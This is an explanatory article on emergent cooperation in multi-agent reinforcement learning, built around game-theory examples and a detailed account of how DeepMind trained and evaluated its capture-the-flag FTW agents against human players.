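# Emergent cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning, from capture-the-flag agents to language-model teams

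## What does it mean for cooperation to emerge among learning agents?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Cooperation is emergent when the agents learn to help one another without being programmed to. In the best-known example, from 2018–19, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents to play capture the flag in a video game, and they learned to guard a base and follow teammates. Researchers have since looked for similar behaviour in games where each agent receives its own reward, and more recently in teams of language models. Whether a given case counts as emergent cooperation depends on what the experimenters rewarded, what each agent could have gained by acting alone, and how one defines "emerge" and "cooperate".

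### Learning from reward

An agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number (the reward) and a new observation. This loop repeats until the episode ends, for instance because one side has won. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it has observed. In most systems relevant to this subject, the policy is a neural network.

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates this with a running example in which robots move about a grid and collect apples. Each robot and apple has a skill level, and the robots standing next to an apple can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the apple's level. A robot can move in four directions, try to collect an apple, or do nothing. At first it acts at random. Learning then shifts its policy towards actions that tended to lead to reward,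 but the robot still occasionally tries others in case one turns out better.

The quantity that learning pushes up is the expected discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. One can read $\gamma$ as a measure of patience. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now adds only about 0.006 to the return; with $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds about 0.37. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues for another step, so $\gamma = 0.95$ means a 5% chance that the game ends after each step. Both readings matter for cooperation because helping others often lowers an agent's reward now and raises it only later, if at all.

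The reward only scores what the robot did, without showing which action would have been right, and this leaves room for behaviour that nobody specified.

### When the others learn too

With several agents, what happens next depends on everyone's actions together. For any one robot the other robots are part of the environment: whether "collect" works on a heavy apple depends on whether another robot is standing there. Let $T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$ be the probability that the world moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ and the others take actions $a_{-i}$. If each agent acts on the current state, then the world that agent $i$ actually experiences is

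$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the policy of agent $j$. The physics, $T$, stays fixed. The policies $\pi_j$ change as the other agents learn, so $T_i$ changes too, and an action that earned nothing early in training may earn a lot later.

When several agents learn at once, each has to adapt to others that keep changing, a problem called non-stationarity or the moving-target problem. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent whose opponent favors rock learns to play paper, the opponent then learns to play scissors, and the two can keep cycling this way. Some proofs show that such learners eventually settle down, but Albrecht and colleagues report that these proofs cover only restricted kinds of game, in some cases just two agents with two actions each. A newer textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still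 puts non-stationarity first among the difficulties that extra agents bring.

The drift can also help. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument that, under certain conditions, a growing number of fellow learners pushes an agent to explore in a consistent direction, past plateaus where its learning might otherwise stall.

The experimenter chooses which other agents an agent trains with. In self-play, it trains with or against current or past copies of itself. In population training, several different agents train at once by playing games with and against one another.

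### Whose action earned the reward?

A team may receive a single reward at the end of a long match, based only on whether it won or lost. Several players may have taken thousands of actions by then, and learning has to make the useful ones more likely. A single agent has to work out which of its past actions affected the result, and a team also has to work out whose actions did. Together, these make up the credit-assignment problem.

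Albrecht and colleagues give the example of three robots that all choose "collect" at the same moment and all receive +1. Two of them together have enough skill to lift an apple, but the third's skill level is too low and its action achieves nothing. Because it still receives the reward, learning strengthens that useless action and the moves that took the robot to the wrong spot.

One remedy is to score combinations of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, rock earns +1 against scissors and −1 against paper. An agent that scores only its own action may conclude that rock is worth 0, but scoring each pair of actions lets it distinguish the two cases. However, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Three robots with six actions each have 216 combinations, and five have 7,776. Another remedy is to estimate what the team would have received if a given robot had done nothing.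 This works when doing nothing is a meaningful default, but in many environments it is unclear what the default should be.

Rewarding each agent for its own results makes learning easier, as Du and colleagues note. It also gives the agents separate interests, so they may have reasons not to help each other.

### Three reward settings

When reward is fully shared, every agent receives the same amount. For example, every robot in a warehouse might score a point whenever any one of them completes an order. No robot can gain at another's expense, so when such a team fails to cooperate, the cause is a lack of skill or coordination.

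In competitive team games such as capture the flag, teammates share a reward and the opposing team receives its negative. Du and colleagues classify these games as mixed because they contain both cooperation and competition. It is useful to separate them from other mixed games, however, because any two players are either fully allied or fully opposed, and no player ever gains by letting a teammate down.

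In a mixed-motive game, each player has its own reward, and the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Drivers in traffic, for example, all want to avoid a collision, but each also wants to get home quickly. An agent in such a game can be competent and still not cooperate, because cooperating doesn't increase its own reward. Cooperation therefore needs more explanation here than in a team game, where teammates share a reward.

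### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Two small games show what can prevent cooperation. In the stag hunt, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms took from a passage in Rousseau, two hunters separately choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. The payoffs below are from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), with the row player's payoff first.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
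| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Cooperating here means hunting stag, which is risky because the other hunter may not do the same. If the other does, cooperating involves no sacrifice, since the hunter gets 4 instead of the 3 from hunting hare. Both hunters like this outcome best, but they need enough trust to reach it. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare does better by hunting hare.

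That last point matters for learning agents because they start out acting almost at random. Against a random partner, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3. Both agents therefore learn to choose hare more often, which lowers the average reward for stag even further. Albrecht and colleagues describe this trap for a version of the game with slightly different hare payoffs.

The prisoner's dilemma has a different structure. These payoffs are also from Skyrms:

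| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, a player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Yet two defectors get 2 points each, while two cooperators get 3. Cooperating means giving up one point, which gives the other player two more. The four payoffs have standard names, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*: temptation (4), reward (3), punishment (2) and sucker (1). A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, although all would do better if all cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma fits that definition, but in the stag hunt defecting is better only if the other hunter is likely to defect too.

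Repetition connects the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt. Suppose that after each round of the dilemma there is a 60% chance of another, and that a player must either always defect or follow a "trigger" strategy, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. Two trigger players expect 3 points a round over an average of 2.5 rounds, or 7.5 in total. Someone who always defects against a trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 7. Two constant defectors expect 5 each, and a trigger player who meets a constant defector expects 4. Each strategy is now the best reply to itself. As Skyrms puts it, repetition turns the problem of cooperation in the dilemma into the problem of the stag hunt, rather than solving it. The 60% chance plays the same role as the discount factor $\gamma$, so an experimenter who sets $\gamma$ too low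 may have ruled out this route to cooperation before training starts.

### What counts as emergent

A behaviour is emergent if the designers specified it in neither the code nor the reward. A robot programmed with the rule "walk to the nearest teammate" follows its teammates because the designers wrote that behaviour into its code. If they instead give the robot a small bonus for every step it spends near a teammate, a practice known as reward shaping, they have specified the behaviour in the reward. If the robots earn reward only for apples and still learn to follow one another, the behaviour is emergent.

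Albrecht and colleagues describe two robots that start in different corners of a grid containing a level-1 apple and a level-2 apple. After training, one robot goes straight to the level-2 apple and waits while the other collects the level-1 apple and then joins it. The pair finish in 13 steps. Nobody programmed or rewarded the waiting. But collecting the level-2 apple takes both robots under the rules, and they are rewarded for collecting it, so the design already implied that both would have to go there. The robots learned the waiting and the order of work in training. I expect many cases to be mixed in this way, so it is worth asking how much of a behaviour the rules had already forced.

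Other writers use "emergent" more strictly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reserves it for behaviours of a whole system that none of its parts shows alone, and excludes new skills, such as tool use, that individual agents develop in multi-agent training. The robots' division of labour would meet that definition, but one robot's habit of waiting might not. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) cites a stronger definition from the philosopher Ted Honderich, under which an emergent property cannot be predicted from, or reduced to, the properties of the parts. That is too strict here, because anyone who knows the apple rules could predict that the two robots will end up side by side, even though nobody told them to wait. Under the code-and-reward test, a behaviour can be emergent even if it is predictable.

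### Cooperation as outcome and as intention

Outside toy games, agents usually have no action labelled "cooperate", so researchers need a definition that applies to whole policies. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines two policies as jointly cooperative if no other pair gives a higher expected total of both players' discounted rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma above, mutual cooperation meets this definition because it gives 6 points in total, while the other outcomes give 5 or 4. In the stag hunt, the joint hunt meets it, with 8 points in total compared with 6 or 3.

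The definition doesn't account for how the players divide the total. If the temptation payoff were 6 instead of 4, the highest total (7) would come from one player exploiting the other, and that outcome would count as cooperative. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) avoids this problem by testing whether language-model agents achieve mutual gains across a range of partners and settings.

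Both measures capture results but not why the agent acted as it did. Biologists have a definition that partly covers the reason without assuming intention, because they apply it to bacteria. In *Microbial Primer*, West and Griffin (2024) define a behaviour as cooperation if it benefits another individual and natural selection favoured it at least partly because of that benefit. Their counterexample is elephant dung. Dung beetles feed and breed in it, but helping beetles is not why elephants produce it.

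With learning agents, training takes the place of natural selection. A robot that collects the apples in a corridor may clear the way for another robot, but if it would have learned to collect them with no other robot present, the benefit to the other robot is a by-product. The robot that waits beside the heavy apple is a better candidate for cooperation. It earned a reward for waiting only because a partner came, and the partner learned to come because it was rewarded too. An experimenter can check such a case by removing the benefit to the partner, training again, and seeing whether the behaviour still appears.

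An agent can cooperate without intending to help. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* uses "cooperation" for behaviour that benefits someone else, and "altruism" for a willingness to give up payoff for another's benefit. The waiting robot gives up nothing on balance, so its behaviour is no evidence of altruism. Showing that an agent intends to help would require evidence about what its network represents of the partner's goals, or at least about how it acts when helping brings it no reward. Most experiments provide neither. They count apples, points or wins, and a report that agents "learned to cooperate" usually means that the other agents ended up better off.

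## How were the capture-the-flag agents trained?

DeepMind trained 30 agents together in millions of short matches, with and against one another. Each agent learned by trial and error, using its own point values for events in the game, and a slower evolutionary process adjusted those values according to which agents won. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues described the method in a 2018 preprint, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, and published a later version in *Science* in 2019. They named the trained agent FTW, for "For The Win".

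### The rules of the game

The game is a modified version of the capture-the-flag mode in Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter from 1999. Each of the two teams has a flag in its base. To score a capture, a player picks up the opposing team's flag by touching it, carries it home, and touches its own team's flag. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

Players can also tag opponents with a gadget. A tagged player drops any flag it was carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. A teammate of the tagged player can pick up the dropped flag by touching it and carry it towards their own base. If a player from the team that owns the flag touches it, the flag immediately returns to that team's base.

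A capture counts only while the scoring team's own flag is at its base. When each team is holding the other's flag, neither can score until someone tags a carrier and recovers a flag. An attacker therefore depends on someone guarding the flag at home, which gives teams of two, the size DeepMind used for training, a reason to split the work. As with the two robots and the heavy apple, the rules account for some of the teamwork that came later.

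### Maps, images and actions

The map changed from match to match, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a layout. Indoor maps were flat mazes. A program placed rooms of random size on a grid of 13 by 13 or 17 by 17 cells, filled the gaps with corridors and removed the dead ends. It then joined half of the layout to a reversed copy, so that both teams had the same terrain. After checking that the maze was solvable and the flags were far enough apart, it rotated the map at random, because agents might otherwise have learned to navigate by the sky. Outdoor maps were open and hilly, with rocks and cacti as obstacles. DeepMind generated 1,000 outdoor maps in advance and reserved ten for testing.

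Each agent received an 84-by-84-pixel colour image of the game from its own viewpoint fifteen times a second. The image included an on-screen display of the agent's team, its shield and the status of the flags, but the agent got no map and no coordinates for the other players. Its network also received its previous action and reward. Some rewarded events happened out of view, such as a teammate picking up a flag in another room, so the reward could provide a little information that the image did not.

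For each image the agent chose one combination of six controls. It could turn left or right by a small or a large amount or not turn (5 options), look up, down or neither (3), sidestep left, right or neither (3), move forward, back or neither (3), tag or not (2), and jump or not (2). This gives

$$5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 540$$

possible actions. The game then repeated the chosen action four times before the next image arrived.

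The agents could not send messages, so each could influence its teammate only through its actions in the game. Each agent also had its own network, which it updated from its own experience. This setup is stricter than usual. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, found that most such systems give agents shared or global information during training, even if each agent must later play from its own observations alone.

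### Scoring events instead of results

Rewarding only the result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) runs into the credit-assignment problem, since each player takes 4,500 actions in a match. DeepMind trained a comparison agent this way, and it learned nothing.

DeepMind fixed the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.99 per step, and 100 steps pass in under seven seconds, so rewards lose value quickly with delay. A reward that arrives ten seconds later counts for 22% of its full value, one that arrives 20 seconds later for 5%, and one that arrives a minute later for about a hundredth of 1%. The final result of a match therefore adds almost nothing to the return for an action in the first minute. If an agent picks up the flag and takes 20 seconds to carry it home, a reward of 6 for the capture adds only about 0.3 to the return at the moment of the pickup.

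The agents therefore needed rewards for events during the match. Quake III already awards points for some of these events. DeepMind's system tracked 13 kinds, which the table below lists with some rows merged.

| Event | Starting sign for FTW agents | Default Quake III points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
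| The agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The agent returns its team's flag | + | 1 |
| The agent tags an opponent who doesn't have the flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag | + | 0 |
| An opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents pick up, return or capture a flag | − | 0 |

Some comparison agents used ordinary reward shaping, learning from the default points in the right-hand column. Each FTW agent instead started with its own internal reward, made up of 13 weights with the signs shown in the middle column and random sizes between 0.1 and 10. Training then adjusted the sizes. Two teammates could therefore receive quite different rewards for the same capture, although they always won or lost together.

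In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's account for general readers, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) wrote that the agents learned from "a single reinforcement signal per match", namely whether their team had won. That description omits that the designers chose the 13 events and decided in advance which were good and which were bad. Every FTW agent began training with a positive reward for a teammate's captures, pickups and returns. By the code-and-reward test, the designers therefore specified that a teammate's success was good for the agent, but not how to bring it about. No row in the table rewards an agent for standing near its own flag or following a teammate, although several reward the results that good guarding tends to produce.

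### Two levels of learning

Training had two objectives, one inside the other. At the inner level, agent $p$ learns a policy $\pi_p$ that collects as much internal reward as possible:

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid \mathbf{w}_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\right]$$

Here $\rho_{p,t}$ is the game event that agent $p$ registers at step $t$, and $\mathbf{w}_p$ is the agent's list of weights, which turns the event into a reward. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over maps, the other players in the match and everyone's actions. The expression is the discounted return from the previous section, with $\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})$ in place of $r_t$.

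The outer level concerns winning:

$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}_p, \phi_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{the team of } \pi_p \text{ wins})\right], \qquad \pi_p = \text{optimise}(J_{\text{inner}}, \mathbf{w}_p, \phi_p)$$

The symbol $\phi_p$ stands for the agent's hyperparameters, the settings that govern how it learns. One of them is the learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the network. The second equation links the levels by showing that the inner level uses the weights $\mathbf{w}_p$ and the settings $\phi_p$ to produce the policy that plays the match. The outer level searches for weights and settings that lead to a winning policy.

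An agent with a large weight for picking up the flag and a small one for capturing it may become good at reaching the enemy base but then lose the flag on the way home. Training at the inner level would do little to correct this, because the agent would already be collecting plenty of internal reward. The lost matches would count against it at the outer level, where an agent with a better balance of weights would have an advantage.

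The inner level uses standard reinforcement learning, which calculates from experience whether to raise or lower each number in the network. The outer level cannot use such a calculation because nobody can write down how a larger reward for pickups would change the chance of winning after another thousand matches. Instead, the method trains many agents with different reward weights and compares them, which requires a measure of how good each agent is.

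### Rating the agents and choosing the players

DeepMind measured skill with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. To extend it to teams, Jaderberg and colleagues assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If $\psi_i$ is the rating of agent $i$, and $m_i$ is the number of times that agent appears in the blue team minus the number of times it appears in the red team, then

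$$P(\text{blue beats red}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\sum_i \psi_i m_i / 400}}$$

Suppose the blue team has players rated 1,200 and 1,000, and the red team has players rated 1,100 and 1,000. Blue's total is 100 points higher, so the formula gives it a 64% chance of winning. To compare two agents directly, the system predicted the result of a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other. This doubles the gap, so an agent rated 100 points higher than another has a predicted 76% chance of winning.

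The formula adds up individual ratings and has no term for how well two particular agents play together. If agents A and B win far more often as partners than either does with anyone else, this can only show up as a slightly higher individual rating for each. An agent raises its rating by doing well with the whole range of partners it meets.

To set up a match, the system picked one agent at random and then drew three others, favouring those of similar skill. The probability of drawing agent $\pi$ to play with agent $\pi_p$ was proportional to

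$$\exp\left(-\frac{\left(P(\pi_p \text{ beats } \pi) - 0.5\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

An equally good agent has $P = 0.5$, which makes the exponent zero and the weight 1. For an agent that $\pi_p$ would beat 80% of the time, the exponent is $-0.09 / 0.0556 = -1.62$ and the weight is 0.20, so the system drew such an agent about a fifth as often as an equal one. At 65% the weight is 0.67, and at 95% it is 0.03. The formula is symmetric, so an agent that would beat $\pi_p$ 80% of the time also had a weight of 0.20. Jaderberg and colleagues chose this weighting because they reasoned that agents learn more from a match when its outcome is uncertain.

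Matchmaking then assigned the four players to the red and blue teams at random, so it chose teammates the same way as opponents. It never drew the same agent twice for a match, so no agent had itself as a partner or could rely on a routine that worked only with an identical player. Basic self-play lacks this safeguard and can also cycle through the same strategies. Partners could still be similar, however, because agents in the population regularly copied one another.

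### Population-based training

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) had introduced the copying procedure a year earlier as a general way to tune hyperparameters. Researchers usually choose these settings by repeating the whole training run many times, or by training many versions in parallel and keeping the best. Population-based training also runs many versions in parallel, but during training it periodically replaces the network and settings of a version that is doing badly with those of a better one, changes the copied settings slightly, and continues training from there.

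The 2017 paper illustrates this with a toy problem that has the same two-level structure as capture the flag. The aim is to maximise

$$Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$$

starting from $\theta_0 = \theta_1 = 0.9$. The learners don't have the formula for $Q$ and can only read off its value. What they can follow step by step is a substitute, $\hat{Q} = 1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$, where $h_0$ and $h_1$ are settings. One learner has $h = (1, 0)$. It brings $\theta_0$ down to zero, leaves $\theta_1$ at 0.9, and ends with $Q \approx 0.4$. The other has $h = (0, 1)$ and gets stuck in the mirror-image position. If instead the weaker learner copies the better one's position every four steps and then slightly changes its own direction, the pair reaches the true maximum of 1.2. In capture the flag, the policy takes the place of $\theta$, the internal reward that of $h$, and the chance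 of winning that of $Q$.

In the toy problem, most of the gain came from copying, and changing the settings added only a little. On more realistic three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, copying both networks and settings worked better than copying either alone. Agents that used the final settings from the start did worse than agents whose settings changed during training. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) gives a reason for this in reinforcement learning. The data an agent learns from shift as its behaviour changes, so a setting that suits it early in training may not suit it later.

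For capture the flag, DeepMind used a population of 30. This is in the middle of the range that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues had recommended, since populations of ten or fewer gave erratic results and the benefit of adding members tailed off above about 40. The agents started far apart, with learning rates that could differ by a factor of 500. The procedure then worked as follows:

1. For each agent, the system periodically sampled another agent and used their ratings to estimate how often a pair of copies of one would beat a pair of copies of the other.
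2. If the estimate met a 70% threshold, the losing agent copied the better agent's policy, internal reward and hyperparameters.
3. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down. One setting, the update interval of the network's slow part, was an exception and got a new random value instead.
4. The agent played at least 1,000 games before it could change again, which left time for the inner level to learn from the new rewards.

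The preprint's wording of the second step is ambiguous. The losing agent copies the better one if "the estimated win probability of an agent" is less than 70%. Read literally, this would make the weaker agent always copy, because its chance of winning is below 50%, and the 70% threshold would have no effect. It seems more likely that the weaker agent copied only when the stronger one had at least a 70% chance of beating it, which corresponds to a gap of about 74 rating points.

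A later DeepMind paper, *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), states its copying rule clearly but doesn't settle how to read the earlier one. The researchers used a similar procedure to train 32 agents to play two-against-two soccer. An agent copied a randomly chosen other if its own expected win rate against that agent was below 47%. That is a gap of only 21 points on their scale, so almost any better agent could be copied, much as in the literal reading of the earlier rule. How readily agents copy one another matters because frequent copying spreads good discoveries quickly but also makes the population more alike, and one reason for having a population was to provide varied teammates and opponents.

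The third step made only small changes. An FTW agent had 13 reward weights and seven other settings, each with a 5% chance of changing by 20%, so on average a copy differed in one value from the agent it was copied from. Four increases are enough to double a weight, but at that rate they would take many rounds of copying. The initial weights were random and could differ by a factor of 100, so much of the early adjustment probably came from selecting the better agents in the starting set.

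Multiplying a number by 0.8 or 1.2 also never changes its sign, so selection could shrink the reward for a teammate's capture but couldn't turn it into a penalty. Throughout training, every agent gained something when its teammate scored.

Liu and colleagues gave this kind of tuning more freedom with their soccer agents, letting it adjust a separate discount factor for each type of reward as well as the weights. Over time, the reward for running towards the ball became less important and was discounted more steeply, while the agents came to value goals further in the future. In capture the flag, the discount factor stayed at 0.99, so any longer-term planning had to depend on the rewards for intermediate events.

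A known weakness of population-based training is that it greedily favours whatever is winning now. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains the problem using learning rates. A good hand-made schedule often keeps the learning rate high for much of training and lowers it late. Lowering it early tends to bring a quick gain, so the method copies agents that do so, and the population ends up worse off than under the hand-made schedule. The method could likewise discard an internal reward that taught agents something that helps only after several thousand games. Jaderberg and colleagues listed this greediness among the limitations of their method, along with the difficulty of keeping the population diverse.

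*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same technique to the later stages of training a language model. In one run, the learning rate rose early and then fell, although nobody had programmed it to. The most successful lineage in that run moved back and forth between quite different settings.

### A network with a fast and a slow part

A single image doesn't show an agent what is behind it, where the bases are in a new maze, or where its teammate went ten seconds ago. The FTW agent therefore used a recurrent neural network, which can retain information about the past by carrying an internal state from one step to the next.

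The network contained two such recurrent parts. The fast part updated its state at every step, or 15 times a second. The slow part updated only once every $\tau$ steps. The interval $\tau$ was one of the settings that population-based training adjusted, within a range of about 5 to 20 steps, so the slow part changed its state somewhere between three times a second and once every 1.3 seconds. At each step information flowed through the network in this order:

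1. An image-processing network turned the 84 by 84 pixels into a shorter list of numbers.
2. The fast part combined this list with the previous action, the previous reward and the latest output of the slow part.
3. The fast part produced a probability distribution over a set of hidden variables, $z_t$, and the network drew one sample from it.
4. From that sample the network computed the probabilities of the available actions, along with an estimate of the reward still to come.

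The slow part received the fast part's state whenever it updated. It also produced a distribution over $z_t$, but this one had to serve as a forecast for the next $\tau$ steps, before the network had processed the images from those steps. A penalty tied the two distributions together. Writing $\mathbb{Q}$ for the fast part's distribution and $\mathbb{P}$ for the slow part's forecast, the network learned to maximise

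$$\mathbb{E}_{z_t \sim \mathbb{Q}}[R_t] - D_{\text{KL}}\left[\mathbb{Q}(z_t) \,\|\, \mathbb{P}(z_t)\right]$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted internal reward from step $t$ on. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. Both distributions here are normal (bell-shaped), and for two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu_q$ and $\mu_p$, the divergence in each dimension is

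$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{(\mu_q - \mu_p)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the fast part's mean is one standard deviation from the forecast, the penalty is 0.5. At three standard deviations it is 4.5, nine times as much, so small corrections are penalized far less than large departures. When an agent is running home with the flag along an empty corridor, the forecast is good, the fast part stays close to it, and the agent keeps running. If an opponent steps out, departing from the forecast is worth the penalty because the agent would otherwise lose the flag. The penalty discourages erratic switching between activities. It also pushes the slow part to make better forecasts, which requires using what it has stored about the past.

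Population-based training also tuned the penalty's weight, which started at a random value between 0.001 and 1 for each agent. A second, weaker penalty kept the slow part's forecast near a fixed normal distribution.

Both parts also had access to an external memory, a design DeepMind had developed earlier called the differentiable neural computer. The memory is a set of slots where the network can store lists of numbers and read them later. The network learned what to write and when to read as it learned everything else, by adjusting its parameters to increase the objective. An agent can use this memory to record the entrance to a base when it first finds it and look it up minutes later.

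Finally, the network was trained on two side tasks. In one, it learned which actions would change parts of the picture. In the other, it predicted from three images whether a reward was about to follow. Because rewards are rare in this game, the system filled half of the examples for the second task with sequences that had led to one. Neither task affected the score, but both were meant to help the network extract useful features from the images while it was earning too few rewards to learn from those alone.

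### The scale of the training

Matches ran in 1,920 parallel copies of the game, which DeepMind called arenas. After every 100 steps, each arena sent the players' recent experience to the programs that updated their networks. Each agent had its own program, which made one update after receiving 32 of these 100-step stretches. The agent's policy had often changed slightly since it played them, so the update included a correction for the difference.

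Each agent trained for two billion steps, or about 450,000 matches. At five minutes a match, this is a little over four years of continuous play. Each match had four agents, so the whole population needed about 3.4 million matches. At normal game speed, each arena would have taken about six days to play its share.

The two levels of learning occurred at very different rates. With 3,200 steps of play per update, an agent's network was updated roughly 625,000 times, always using internal rewards and the side tasks. Because an agent had to wait 1,000 games between copies, it could copy another agent at most about 450 times. Winning or losing a match affected what it learned only through this copying.

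## What did the capture-the-flag agents learn, and did they cooperate?

The trained agents beat experienced human players by a wide margin and developed habits that look like teamwork, such as guarding their base. Quick reactions and accurate tagging explain part of the margin, but probably not all of it. Whether the agents cooperated depends partly on the definition of cooperation. DeepMind reported no experiment that clearly separates helping a teammate from playing well alongside one.

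### The tournament with human players

For the main test, Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and ran five tournaments of eight people each. After two practice games against scripted bots, each person played seven matches with teammates and opponents chosen at random from the other people, FTW agents, and FTW agents built without the two timescales. The players didn't know who was human and could not talk to one another. The maps were new to everyone, including the agents.

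Teams of two humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per match than teams of two FTW agents, and no human pair beat an agent pair. A person beat two agents only when playing alongside another agent, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time. That 5% is probably only a few wins, because forty people playing seven matches each makes at most 280 matches, spread over many combinations of players.

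Other published figures make the contest look closer. Alphr's *Google DeepMind’s AI is becoming adept at team eSports* gave win probabilities of 74% for the agents, 52% for strong human players and 43% for average ones. These appear to be averages over a mix of teammates and opponents, which would explain how strong humans exceeded 50% when no human pair had beaten two agents. The strong players were the top eight of the 40 participants. Li and colleagues say the agents won more than 70% of the time in most scenarios. These included teams of one to four players and mazes smaller and larger than the usual tournament map, although the agents had trained only in teams of two.

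DeepMind also surveyed the participants. In an account for general readers, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that people rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players, but they didn't report any figures or the survey questions. According to PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*, most of the teammates that people preferred were machines. Because the players didn't know which teammates were agents, their attitudes to AI are unlikely to explain the ratings, but the agents' skill might. The agents captured far more flags than people did, and a player may well describe a teammate who wins matches as collaborative. Ruling this out would have required comparing human and artificial teammates who played equally well.

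### Reactions and aim

Human players had sharper images, more frames per second, and finer controls than the agents, which helped them tag opponents at long range. About 17% of human tags hit an opponent more than five map units away, compared with 0.5% of the agents' tags.

The agents were much better than humans at tagging opponents at short range. After an opponent came into view, an FTW agent took 258 milliseconds on average to attempt a tag, compared with 559 for a human. The agents succeeded in 80% of their attempts, and humans in 48%.

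To find out how much tagging accuracy mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues cancelled some of the trained agents' successful tags in games against scripted bots of medium skill. As the agents' accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, slightly below the human level, their chance of winning fell from 100% to 90%. At human-level accuracy, they still won more often than people did against the same bots, but their average lead in flags was about the same as people's. Much of the 16-flag gap may therefore have come from better tagging. The agents were not retrained with the handicap, though, so their style of play may not have suited their lower accuracy.

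The researchers used the same method to slow the agents down. The agents' results got worse only when their average time to a successful tag rose above 375 milliseconds. At 448 milliseconds, still much faster than the human average of 627, their win rate had dropped to 85%.

To address reaction time more directly, DeepMind later trained new agents that received every image 267 milliseconds late, a lag comparable to the reaction times of human video-game players. Jaderberg and colleagues reported that strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they captured, picked up and recovered flags more often. This is the best evidence that the agents were better at something besides tagging, but it doesn't show whether that was teamwork or another skill, such as finding their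 way around a maze.

Some press reports merged the two studies. Lu (2019), in *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players*, and PBS both described the delay as part of the tournament with the 16-flag gap. But the 2018 preprint had already reported that gap, using agents without the delay.

### What each part of the training added

DeepMind also trained simpler agents, each lacking some part of the full method. One trained by self-play and rewarded only for match results learned nothing, and its rating stayed near that of an agent acting at random. Another, trained by self-play with Quake's default points, became competent, but its rating levelled off below that of strong humans. The full FTW agent passed average humans after about 100,000 training games and strong humans after about 180,000.

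These ratings reflect tagging, navigation and teamwork combined. To isolate cooperation, Jaderberg and colleagues used a variant called fetch, which is capture the flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent had to bring home as many flags as they could on unfamiliar indoor maps. Most of the agents had never trained on this variant. The table shows the average score over 10,000 matches.

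| Pair of players | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's default points | 9 |
| Population training with Quake's default points | 14 |
| Scripted bots | 14 |
| FTW without the two timescales | 23 |
| Full FTW | 37 |
| FTW without the two timescales, trained only on fetch | 30 |
| Full FTW, trained only on fetch | 44 |

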